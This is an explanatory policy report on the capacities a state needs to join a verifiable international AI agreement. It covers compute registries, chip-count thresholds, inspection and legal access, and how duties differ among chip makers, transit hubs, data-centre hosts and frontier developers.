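# What a State Needs Before It Can Join a Verifiable AI Agreement

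## What a verifiable AI agreement would ask of its members

A verifiable AI agreement is an agreement between states on the development of artificial intelligence under which the other members, or an international body, can check whether each state complies. Governments have had such arrangements for nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles for decades, but none is in force for AI. There are also no rules for accession, the formal act by which a state joins an agreement that others have already concluded. The requirements for joining therefore have to be inferred from researchers' published proposals and from treaties that already check compliance, above all the nuclear ones.

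Three publications describe in some detail what states might sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, article by article. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants to halt progress toward AI far smarter than humans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an inspection agency and a chip-trading pact modelled on nuclear agreements and institutions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, examines which kinds of agreement states could check at all, but does not include a draft treaty.

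All three make checking central because a state rarely wants to restrict itself unless its rivals do the same, and a promise that nobody can check gives it little assurance that they have. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles let Washington and Moscow consider more kinds of deals and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. In outline, a member of an AI agreement would declare its large stocks of AI chips, admit inspectors to the sites that hold them, control exports, and act when someone inside or outside its borders breaks the rules.

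### Why the proposals regulate chips

Building a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its day, takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information that a person can carry across a border undetected. Computing power comes from AI chips, specialised processors that are housed by the thousand in data centres and use a great deal of electricity. Harack and colleagues build their verification schemes around chips because checkable controls are easier to place on a physical asset than on data or algorithms. Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can predict this with confidence before training, so a limit on training computation serves as a proxy.

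Such a limit is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and puts runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 processor, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about efficiency, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny, would take the same chips about two centuries. A developer who wants a frontier model this year therefore needs many chips, and a building full of them has a visible footprint and a conspicuous power supply.

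There are also few manufacturers. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports. With so few manufacturers, a verification body could in principle track new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging chip industry is an exception, which matters a good deal because China would have to be a leading member.

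This case for chips rests on an assumption that may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which sixteen chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could complete in a week. They propose restricting research into better algorithms, which would be much more intrusive than counting hardware and would affect members that have AI researchers but hardly any chips. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would be far less compelling if scaling stopped producing better models or if developers learned to spread training across distant sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training this way, and conclude that verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large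 ones. If they are right, many more states would have data centres to declare.

The size of a cluster also affects who has to find it. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents without the host's help, but their draft makes members declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. (An agreement's covered compute is the chips and clusters large enough to fall under its rules.) Foreign governments can see little between those two sizes, so the host state has to find these clusters itself, through compulsory reporting, distributors' sales records and, where it suspects smuggling, the police. A state that cannot do this could sign in good faith and still file an unreliable declaration.

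### Safeguards as the working model

The closest working example is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A national office first keeps accounts of the nuclear material at each facility and of what moves in and out. The state reports these figures to the IAEA and updates them as stocks change. The IAEA then sends inspectors to compare the accounts with the material on site, and leaves equipment in place between visits. Scher and colleagues quote agency figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Because the inspectors verify the state's own count, they have very little to verify if the state lacks working accounts.

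Some critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that the finished model may be intangible but the training run is not, since it needs costly equipment and a great deal of energy. Critics also point out that the leading states broadly agreed on the nuclear danger when the IAEA began in 1957, but do not agree in the same way about AI. Belfield's answer to this objection is weaker. He sees considerable agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security, grants that scientists are much less sure about the risks of future generations of models, and expects government testing to supply the missing evidence.

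The third step also differs from nuclear verification. An inspector who has counted the chips still does not know whether they are running a finished model for customers or training a prohibited one. Scher and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as linking chips with low-bandwidth cables, because training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. They also want on-site inspectors until better tools mature. Whether functions built into the chips could one day take over part of this work is contested. The nuclear analogy is close for the first two steps, which are the state's responsibility.

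### Three proposals and what they ask of ordinary members

The MIRI draft is the most demanding. The United States and China form the first Executive Council, which oversees a verification body that collects declarations and coordinates inspections. Every other member has roughly the following obligations. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, it must locate all its covered compute, move it into declared facilities and submit a register, which it must then update at least every 90 days. It must report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance, and the run may start only after inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, approve it in writing. It must accept continuous verification at declared facilities. The Council can call a challenge inspection of a suspected site up to 20 times a year, and the member must open the site within 24 hours. If the verification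 body cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off.

Members apply a presumption of approval to sales of AI chips to other members and a presumption of denial to sales to outsiders, and the verification body tracks both. Exporting chipmaking equipment requires the Council's consensus even when the buyer is a member, because a state might join, build up an industry and then leave. Each member also changes its laws where necessary and sets up or empowers a domestic agency to keep in touch with AI researchers and penalise prohibited research.

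Under the draft, a member accused of a violation by another member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits members to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, including in non-member states, and obliges other members not to retaliate. A small state that signed would therefore be endorsing in advance military action that it would probably take no part in.

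In return, members keep access to AI chips that non-members lose, and only the Council's members pay for the regular budget. Ordinary members have little say in decisions. They may request an inspection or recommend an amendment, but the Council decides on both, and amendments take effect by consensus of the Council alone. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as best guesses that would need further study, and they do not claim that the political will for such a treaty exists. They also allow for participation without membership. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound and accept inspections, much as it already admits IAEA inspectors without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement that confines nuclear weapons to a few states.

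Belfield proposes that governments first regulate their own developers, requiring them to notify the authorities before large training runs, report on their security, disclose large data centres and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards, monitor compliance and, in time, send auditors into data centres. Like the IAEA, it would have a dual mandate to police the technology and promote it, so it would also help members with skills and computing infrastructure for frontier AI. Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly, noting that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

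The incentive comes from a second agreement, the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield models on the NPT. A state could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Belfield's scheme therefore requires a state to show that its regulation works before it can import chips, whereas a state that joins under the MIRI draft takes on duties and keeps its chips under supervision. Belfield thinks frontier governance can focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies, which few countries host. But the import rule, as he states it, applies to any country that wants advanced chips, including one with no frontier developer to regulate. How much regulation such a country should have to show is one of the harder questions for any entry requirement.

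He also contrasts his agency with an earlier proposal for an International AI Organisation, which would certify whole jurisdictions, somewhat as the world's civil aviation body does. His agency would focus mainly on projects, meaning firms and their computing clusters, and might inspect them itself. He calls the difference a matter of degree, but it affects what a member needs. Certifying a jurisdiction means examining its national regulator. An agency that inspects clusters directly can make up for some of the regulator's weakness, though someone still has to tell it that the clusters exist.

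Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI development and use. They conclude that states could already verify agreements to pool resources, as well as agreements to transfer knowledge or resources if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could with about five years of serious effort. Given the same effort, the paper rates verification of emergency detection and response only a "maybe", and the prospects for verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons would remain limited.

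That finding is hard to reconcile with the MIRI draft, which is largely a set of rules on what data centres compute and which Scher and colleagues think would be technically sufficient if implemented now. The difference arises partly because Harack and colleagues look for methods that would work even inside military and intelligence facilities without exposing secrets, whereas Scher and colleagues would station inspectors next to the chips and shut down whatever the inspectors cannot verify, though they allow gentler treatment of sensitive sites. A state that insisted on secrecy would wait for the methods Harack and colleagues are looking for.

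The Oxford report says that in some agreements each state has to act as both "Prover", showing that it complies, and "Verifier", judging whether others do. Verifying would cost ordinary members more, because it takes people who can understand another country's evidence. Harack and colleagues recommend steps for governments to take now, including building domestic expertise on AI and its verification, developing their own tests for AI models and keeping part of them secret, tracking AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and placing AI facilities away from sensitive sites, such as those with advanced military hardware, so that a later inspection would reveal less.

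### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed on much less. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments confirmed the incident channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while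 Xi called for its development to stay under human control (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

The two met again in November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that AI needs careful watching.

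The two governments have not made public any means of checking either understanding. An incident channel depends on each side choosing to use it. The understanding on military decisions is close to the area where Harack and colleagues see the least hope for verification. Because that understanding is unwritten, the two sides could not easily settle a dispute over what it covers. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures, and the channel could be read as a first step of that kind. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen are evidence against that reading, at least for any agreement that depends on an international regulator.

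Neither arrangement gives a third country anything to join. Washington has meanwhile pursued narrower arrangements, including Pax Silica, a US-led accord on chip supply chains. It still restricts China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. Export rules of this kind are the part of a future agreement that most governments already have to deal with.

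## Which capacities credible membership requires, and of whom

A state's membership is credible when the other members have reason, beyond the state's own word, to believe that it keeps the rules, and would probably find out if it stopped. A government that enforces its export rules well can still lack credibility if other governments cannot tell that it does. A capacity prerequisite is a legal, administrative or technical ability that a state must have before the others admit it, or before its membership counts as credible. A state could meet the requirements for admission and for credibility years apart, and much of the dispute over entry requirements comes from treating the two as the same.

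### Complying, showing and checking

To comply, a state must make sure the rules are followed on its own territory. The people who train models, run large clusters and sell chips mostly work for private firms, so the state needs regulators, customs officers and police. How many it needs depends on how much there is to control. A country without a large cluster, for example, already complies with a limit on training.

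To show that it complies, a state needs records and an office responsible for them. Scher and colleagues want each member's register to give the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of every AI chip in a covered cluster. If a state's few clusters are used for nothing prohibited but appear on no list, the state complies but cannot show it. By contrast, a state with good records may discover that a company has carried out a prohibited run, and the MIRI draft then requires the state to halt and report the run. Although that state failed to prevent a breach, its partners have more reason to trust its next declaration.

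*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking other members into two tasks: confirming that they use their declared computing power as they claim, and establishing that nobody is using undeclared computing power, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The paper describes six ways to gather the evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that record such things as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three still need considerable research. National intelligence is the only method for which the paper lists possible unilateral use as an advantage, and few states have services that could do this well. The MIRI draft accordingly lets the United States and China run their own verification efforts and gives them all the information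 that the verification body collects, while other members contribute whatever means they have.

A state can be a credible member without being able to check others. It would have to trust the judgment of those who can, which may be a good reason for it to hesitate before joining. The agreement as a whole does need enough competent checkers, preferably more than two if third countries distrust both Washington and Beijing.

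### Political will and legal authority

A government can have all of these abilities and still not intend to keep its word. North Korea was once a party to the NPT and could presumably account for the plutonium it produced. Yet Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA called for a special inspection there after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

A state may also have willing ministers and good engineers but no law that lets an official, let alone a foreign inspector, into a private data centre. When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress had to pass an implementation act in 1998 and the Commerce Department had to write regulations to bind American companies. An agreement on AI would need similar laws. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, sketches a US-Chinese arrangement in which national law would oblige laboratories,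 cloud providers and cluster operators to produce tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. The MIRI draft would also require members to void any employment contract that forbids staff to report violations. It allows 24 hours for opening a suspected site, so if a member's constitution requires a court order for entry to private premises, a judge would have to issue one within that time.

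Other members need to know which of these things a member lacks, because different gaps look the same from outside but need different remedies. Baker and colleagues note that treaty partners can treat a refusal to cooperate as presumed evidence of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A member that missed the 24-hour deadline because no judge was available would then look the same as one that had used the time to move its chips.

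### From accounting to credibility

The case for making a chip count a condition of membership runs as follows:

1. A state's promise is credible only if the other members can find out whether it is keeping it.
2. To find out whether a state is keeping a promise about AI chips, they need to know which covered chips it has and where they are.
3. Only the state itself can tell them.
4. A state that cannot account for its chips cannot tell them.

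A state that cannot account for its chips therefore cannot make a credible promise about them. The argument is valid, but each premise needs some revision.

Credibility depends less on whether others can detect a breach than the argument assumes. A country with no large clusters, no chip trade and no spare electricity can be believed without inspection when it says it will not train a frontier model this year. Credibility also comes in degrees. In early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A more defensible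 premise is that a promise is credible to the extent that others would probably learn of a breach large enough to matter.

How large a miscount members can tolerate depends on the agreement's compute limits. Under the efficiency assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 untracked H100-equivalents would, if networked, take about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level the MIRI draft prohibits, and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Members could therefore tolerate a miscount of that size under the higher limit but not under the MIRI draft. They can also learn of a breach without a full inventory, since a whistleblower, an interview or an intercepted message can reveal a prohibited run. But Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three personnel-based methods as unclear, and a lack of whistleblower reports is weak evidence of compliance when nobody knows how many sites whistleblowers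 might have worked at. Without an inventory, members could still catch a violator but would find it hard to confirm that an honest state is complying.

The claim that only the host can supply the count is the weakest of the four. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that the research institute Epoch AI builds from satellite images, permits and other open sources. Epoch AI estimates that by September 2026 the database covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing power at only 86 sites. Governments have better tools for finding large sites, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find sites with 1,000 chips and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Outsiders can also use sellers' records of who bought what. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing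 power at the end of 2025, so Washington could learn a good deal by asking those five companies.

These records do not trace chips after the first sale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of chips to unnamed "other" customers, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, and tracks who owns chips but not where they are. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China via Malaysia. Outsiders can count large sites and first sales fairly well, but they need the host's help to count small clusters and resold chips.

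A state that cannot count its own AI chips could let someone else count them. Scher and colleagues would allow countries to enlist outside help in finding clusters. Requiring states to do the counting themselves would also disqualify many rich ones. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* observes that countries treat AI computing infrastructure as a strategic asset but do not systematically track where it is.

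The remaining, narrower requirement is that someone with lawful access to the country can find the chips that outsiders cannot see, and that the state can grant that access. The state can borrow staff, software and equipment for the search, but not the legal authority to make private owners on its territory admit the searchers. Of all the capacities discussed here, that authority is therefore the strongest candidate for a condition of entry.

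### Admitting a state before it can count

Under the MIRI draft, only members have to admit inspectors. If a state with weak institutions already has chips, excluding it for poor records would leave the other members to monitor those chips by satellite and intelligence alone, without inspectors inside the country who could help find them. Admitting the state might be the quickest way to get the chip count required for entry.

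An unfounded clean report can do more harm than no report. Inspectors who visit three declared sites and find them in order have learned nothing about an undeclared fourth. If the verification body then announces that it found no discrepancies, other members may take this as assurance about the whole country and direct their intelligence services elsewhere. Under the MIRI draft, a state with poor records could also buy chips more easily by joining, because sales between members carry a presumption of approval.

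The objection concerns access for inspectors, and the reply concerns what the verification body later announces and what trade follows. An agreement could satisfy both by admitting the state and sending inspectors at once, but withholding a clean report until the state's records pass inspection. The nuclear system already partly separates the two jobs. The IAEA's 1997 Additional Protocol lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material, a separate task from confirming the accounts a state has filed.

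Trade is harder to hold back because access to chips is the main thing an ordinary member gains, and a state that had to wait years for it might see little reason to sign. The draft already requires the verification body to approve every transfer of AI chips in advance. The body could use that power to approve shipments to a new member only for sites where its inspectors are permanently present. That would largely preserve the incentive to sign, although exporters and the new member would both press the body to relax the rule early.

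### Where the chips are

The number of states these questions concern depends on the measure. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large, interconnected data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), also cites Oxford researchers but puts the number of countries at 32. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*.

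*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier study from the same university (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), sorted countries into a "Compute North" that can train models, a "Compute South" better suited to running them, and a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips in public clouds. On the newer count, roughly 160 states would be in the desert. That overstates their lack of computing power, because such counts cover only the public clouds of large providers and leave out private and government clusters. They also show which types of chip a place has but not how many, a limitation the OECD acknowledges in its own version of the method.

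AI computing is much more concentrated when measured by quantity. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosted around 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China around 15 percent. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories AI data centres from public evidence and places 67 percent of the 13.8 gigawatts it identified for 2024 in the United States. If companies carry out their announced plans, the total will reach 48.5 gigawatts in 2030, with 73 percent in the United States and 93 percent in the ten largest national markets.

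An inventory built from public evidence probably misses a good deal of China's computing capacity. Xie and colleagues put that capacity at 2.5 gigawatts in 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's ownership estimates, gives China about 11 percent of a world total of roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, or already more than 3 gigawatts. Measured in H100-equivalents, China's share falls to about 5 percent, because its chips do less work per watt. If an agreement set duties by share of the world total, China's duties would therefore differ considerably depending on whether the total was measured in gigawatts or H100-equivalents.

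Countries outside the top ten have a small share, but it is large in absolute terms. Xie and colleagues attribute 7 percent of 48.5 gigawatts to them, or about 3.4 gigawatts. An H100 draws 700 watts and a data centre needs roughly twice its chips' power, so this would be enough for more than two million H100s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

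Poor countries host very little computing capacity. High-income countries had 97 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers in June 2025, according to the World Bank. Africa has just over 140 commercial data centres, most of them in South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya, and much of West and Central Africa has daily blackouts, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). But a state's income does not reliably predict its place in the supply chain. Developing countries account for about half of the world's AI hardware exports, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, and attract about 40 percent of foreign investment projects in new data centres. These figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, as summarised in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekanın güç deposu veri merkezleri*.

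### Five kinds of state and their duties

A state's duties therefore depend more on what it does with chips than on its wealth. The rough breakdown below combines the MIRI draft, which has the fullest list of obligations, with the safety testing that Belfield proposes for developers.

| Kind of state | To comply | To show that it complies | To help check others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no AI chips (most low-income states) | Prevent loose chips from building up into a covered cluster; outlaw prohibited training and research | File a short or empty register, with import records behind it; open a suspected site within 24 hours | Pass on what whistleblowers report |
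| Transit hub (Malaysia) | Screen shipments and re-exports; prosecute smugglers | Give 14 days' notice of each transfer; keep custody records | Share customs data with sending and receiving states |
| Data-centre host (United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom) | Find covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities; bind operators by law | Update the full register every 90 days; accept permanent verification on site | Report what it learns about foreign tenants |
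| Maker of chips or chip equipment (Taiwan, the Netherlands) | Halt production that nobody can track; export equipment only with approval | Admit monitors from fabrication through to installation | Open sales records, against which others can test a buyer's declaration |
| Developer of frontier models (United States, China) | Stop runs above the limit; police restricted research; test models | Hand over training code, data and expected computation for each reported run; share test results | Run its own verification effort; judge other members' evidence |

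Many states belong in more than one row and have the duties of each. Malaysia exports AI hardware, lies on a suspected smuggling route and hosts large AI data centres in Johor, two of which Epoch AI tracks. The United States belongs in three or four rows.

The duties also differ in kind. A state with almost no chips has little to do in order to comply, but only decent import records can show that its register is empty because it has no chips, and not because it failed to look for them. Nuclear safeguards reduce the duties of states with little nuclear material, and an AI agreement might do the same for states with few chips. States that make chips are valuable as checkers even without intelligence services or frontier laboratories, because their sales records let others test every buyer's declaration. Only a handful of countries need the most specialised skill in the table, testing frontier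 models, and others could rely on pooled testing.

### A poor state with a foreign company's data centre

Suppose a small, poor state leases land and sells electricity to a foreign company, which builds a one-gigawatt data centre there. By the same arithmetic as before, the site could hold about 700,000 H100s, about 4 percent of the current world stock. The state would have a host's duties but only the administration of a country with almost no chips. This case is still largely hypothetical. Outside the United States, China and Europe, the gigawatt-scale projects that Europe 2031 lists are in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, none of which is both small and poor.

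Counting the chips would be the easy part, because there is one site, visible from orbit, and both the operator and the manufacturer know how many chips went into it. The state sells the site its electricity, so it can also check the declared count against the power bill. An operator that declared half its chips would have to explain why its bill was twice as high as expected. Generators on the site would weaken this check, and they are becoming common. Xie and colleagues expect them to supply 20 percent of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030.

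The state could not tell what the chips were computing, but richer states cannot reliably do so yet either. Requiring hosts to do this before joining would keep out nearly every state, so the verification body's staff would have to do what they could on site.

It can be hard to tell which state is responsible for a cluster. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and that joint ventures own some data centres. The landlord, the operator, the owner of the chips and the developer that rents them could each come from a different country. Scher and colleagues hold each member responsible for every covered cluster within its jurisdiction, which suggests that the host state is responsible. Their rules on research are more flexible. If a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third, each state is responsible for the part that takes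 place under its jurisdiction.

For the data centre, that approach would involve the operator's home state, which is often better placed to act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that, weighted by investment, American companies operate 48 percent of them and domestic companies only 11 percent. The study could not attribute another 36 percent, so these shares are rough. It concludes that operators give the US government leverage over chips already installed abroad, and that building data centres locally does not guarantee the host control over them. The home state could order the company to keep records and obey the training limits. The host would be responsible for access, which only it can grant.

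The host would then need relatively little. It would need a law that admits inspectors within a day and overrides the lease, customs officers who record chips entering and leaving, and a small national authority to collect the operator's records and compare them with electricity meter readings. The site would also have to be accessible, and the MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach it within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The state would do best to write these terms into the lease before signing, since a company could claim damages if they were added later. But before signing, a poor country that wants the investment is least inclined to make demands, and a company that disliked inspection could look for a less demanding host.

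The arrangement fails if the operator's home state stays outside the agreement, because only the host could then compel the company to do anything. The other members would then have good reason to withhold further chips until the verification body had its own staff on site. They would still have little reason to refuse the host's accession, since without it they would have no right to station inspectors at a site with 700,000 chips.

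## Counting a country's AI chips

The national authority in that example would work mainly from a compute registry, an official record of who owns each covered chip, where it is and when it changes hands. Other registers list AI models or data centres instead of chips. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU also has a register of data centres, which must report their energy use if they have at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Cloud providers keep records of each client that rents computing power, but these records normally stay inside the company.

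Only the first of these records would let inspectors notice missing chips. A register of buildings would look the same after an operator had moved half its chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also say that chips are easier to track than data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, probably only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, but fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year with existing technology, given the political will.

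### What the registry records

No sharp line separates AI chips from other processors, so a registry needs a rule for which ones to list. Scher and Thiergart borrow the tests in US export controls, which look at a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. The MIRI draft applies its test to groups of chips. It scores each chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which gives an H100 a score of 15,824, and then adds up the scores. A group is covered if its total score or total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The memory test is meant to stop people from spreading a prohibited training run over many slow chips with large memories.

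Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or sit in servers whose links to each other carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are covered, but two are not.

The register in the MIRI draft records details of the chips in each covered group and the connections between them, but not the owner's name. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a fuller record, which would begin when the chip is made and include its ownership history and declared use. Belfield proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report a chip's transfers from the factory until its destruction, and argues that these companies are sophisticated enough to do so. If both sellers and buyers report, an authority can compare two accounts of the same shipment.

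Repair and scrapping need their own rules, because a chip that somebody has written off is easy to divert. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as working until the verification body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so no one repairs them for use at an undeclared site.

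Inspectors then have to compare the entries with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared data centres and check that a random sample of the listed chips is present. They also propose adding cameras and perimeter controls if operators could move chips between visits.

Penalties have to exceed the profit from cheating. An H100 cost about $31,000 at 2025 prices, so a $1 million fine would not deter a company that could sell a hundred off the books for more than $3 million. The verification body could also refuse to approve the company's next shipment, which costs the state nothing to administer. Rewards for informants would help an authority with few investigators. Baker and colleagues note that the US securities regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines their tips help bring in. An operator that promptly reports its own mistake should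 pay little or nothing, because otherwise it has a reason to hide it.

A complete registry would also show competitors, thieves and hostile governments how much computing power each company has and where it is. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could check limited samples of sales data without seeing all of it. For monitoring equipment, Baker and colleagues point to the IAEA's practice, in which inspectors read the devices' logs on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner may open a random sample of devices to check for hidden functions. A registry could work similarly if the national authority kept the full entries and let inspectors open the ones they picked. The MIRI draft rules this out by requiring each member to send its whole register to the verification body, which shares what it collects with the United States and China. A company in a third country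 would in effect disclose its capacity to the governments of its largest competitors.

### Why the threshold is 16 chips

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would need two years to complete a prohibited run, which makes unlisted chips impractical for the purpose. They think the threshold, combined with the ban on research into better algorithms, is plausibly low enough to stop AI capabilities from advancing. Very few individuals own that many AI chips, so the threshold hardly affects hobbyists. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to eight.

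Other proposals set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the figures in eight proposals. *A Narrow Path* would regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* from 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. Both prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit, so they don't need to cover small clusters. The size of a country's registry therefore depends on the training limit that the agreement adopts. A small state might have only a few operators to register if the threshold were 1,000 H100s, but at 16 it would also have to list universities and medium-sized firms.

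Outsiders could do little to check those smaller entries. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. The authority would depend on owners' reports and sales records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favours a comparatively low threshold for registration, because a registry would cost little to manage and would make it easier to extend oversight later if the smaller clusters turned out to be dangerous. That is reasonable as far as the cost of adding entries goes, but most of the work is finding owners who have not reported, which gets harder as clusters shrink.

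### Chips sold before the registry opens

A registry that listed only new chips would miss millions already in use. AI chips typically last only a few years, so new ones will soon outnumber the old. But Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

Governments would need a census of AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that one based on chipmakers' records would achieve very high coverage relatively easily. A few multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require these companies to keep records.

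Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but that its database of sites covers less than half of the world's AI computing power. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. These figures come from public sources. A government that can demand sales records should do better, but it would still miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

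A state would ask chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, and firms that build servers around their chips, such as Dell and Lenovo, for their sales over the previous few years. It would compare these with what owners declared and send inspectors where the two did not match. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying owners to declare their chips, for example by buying the chips or subsidising electricity at monitored sites.

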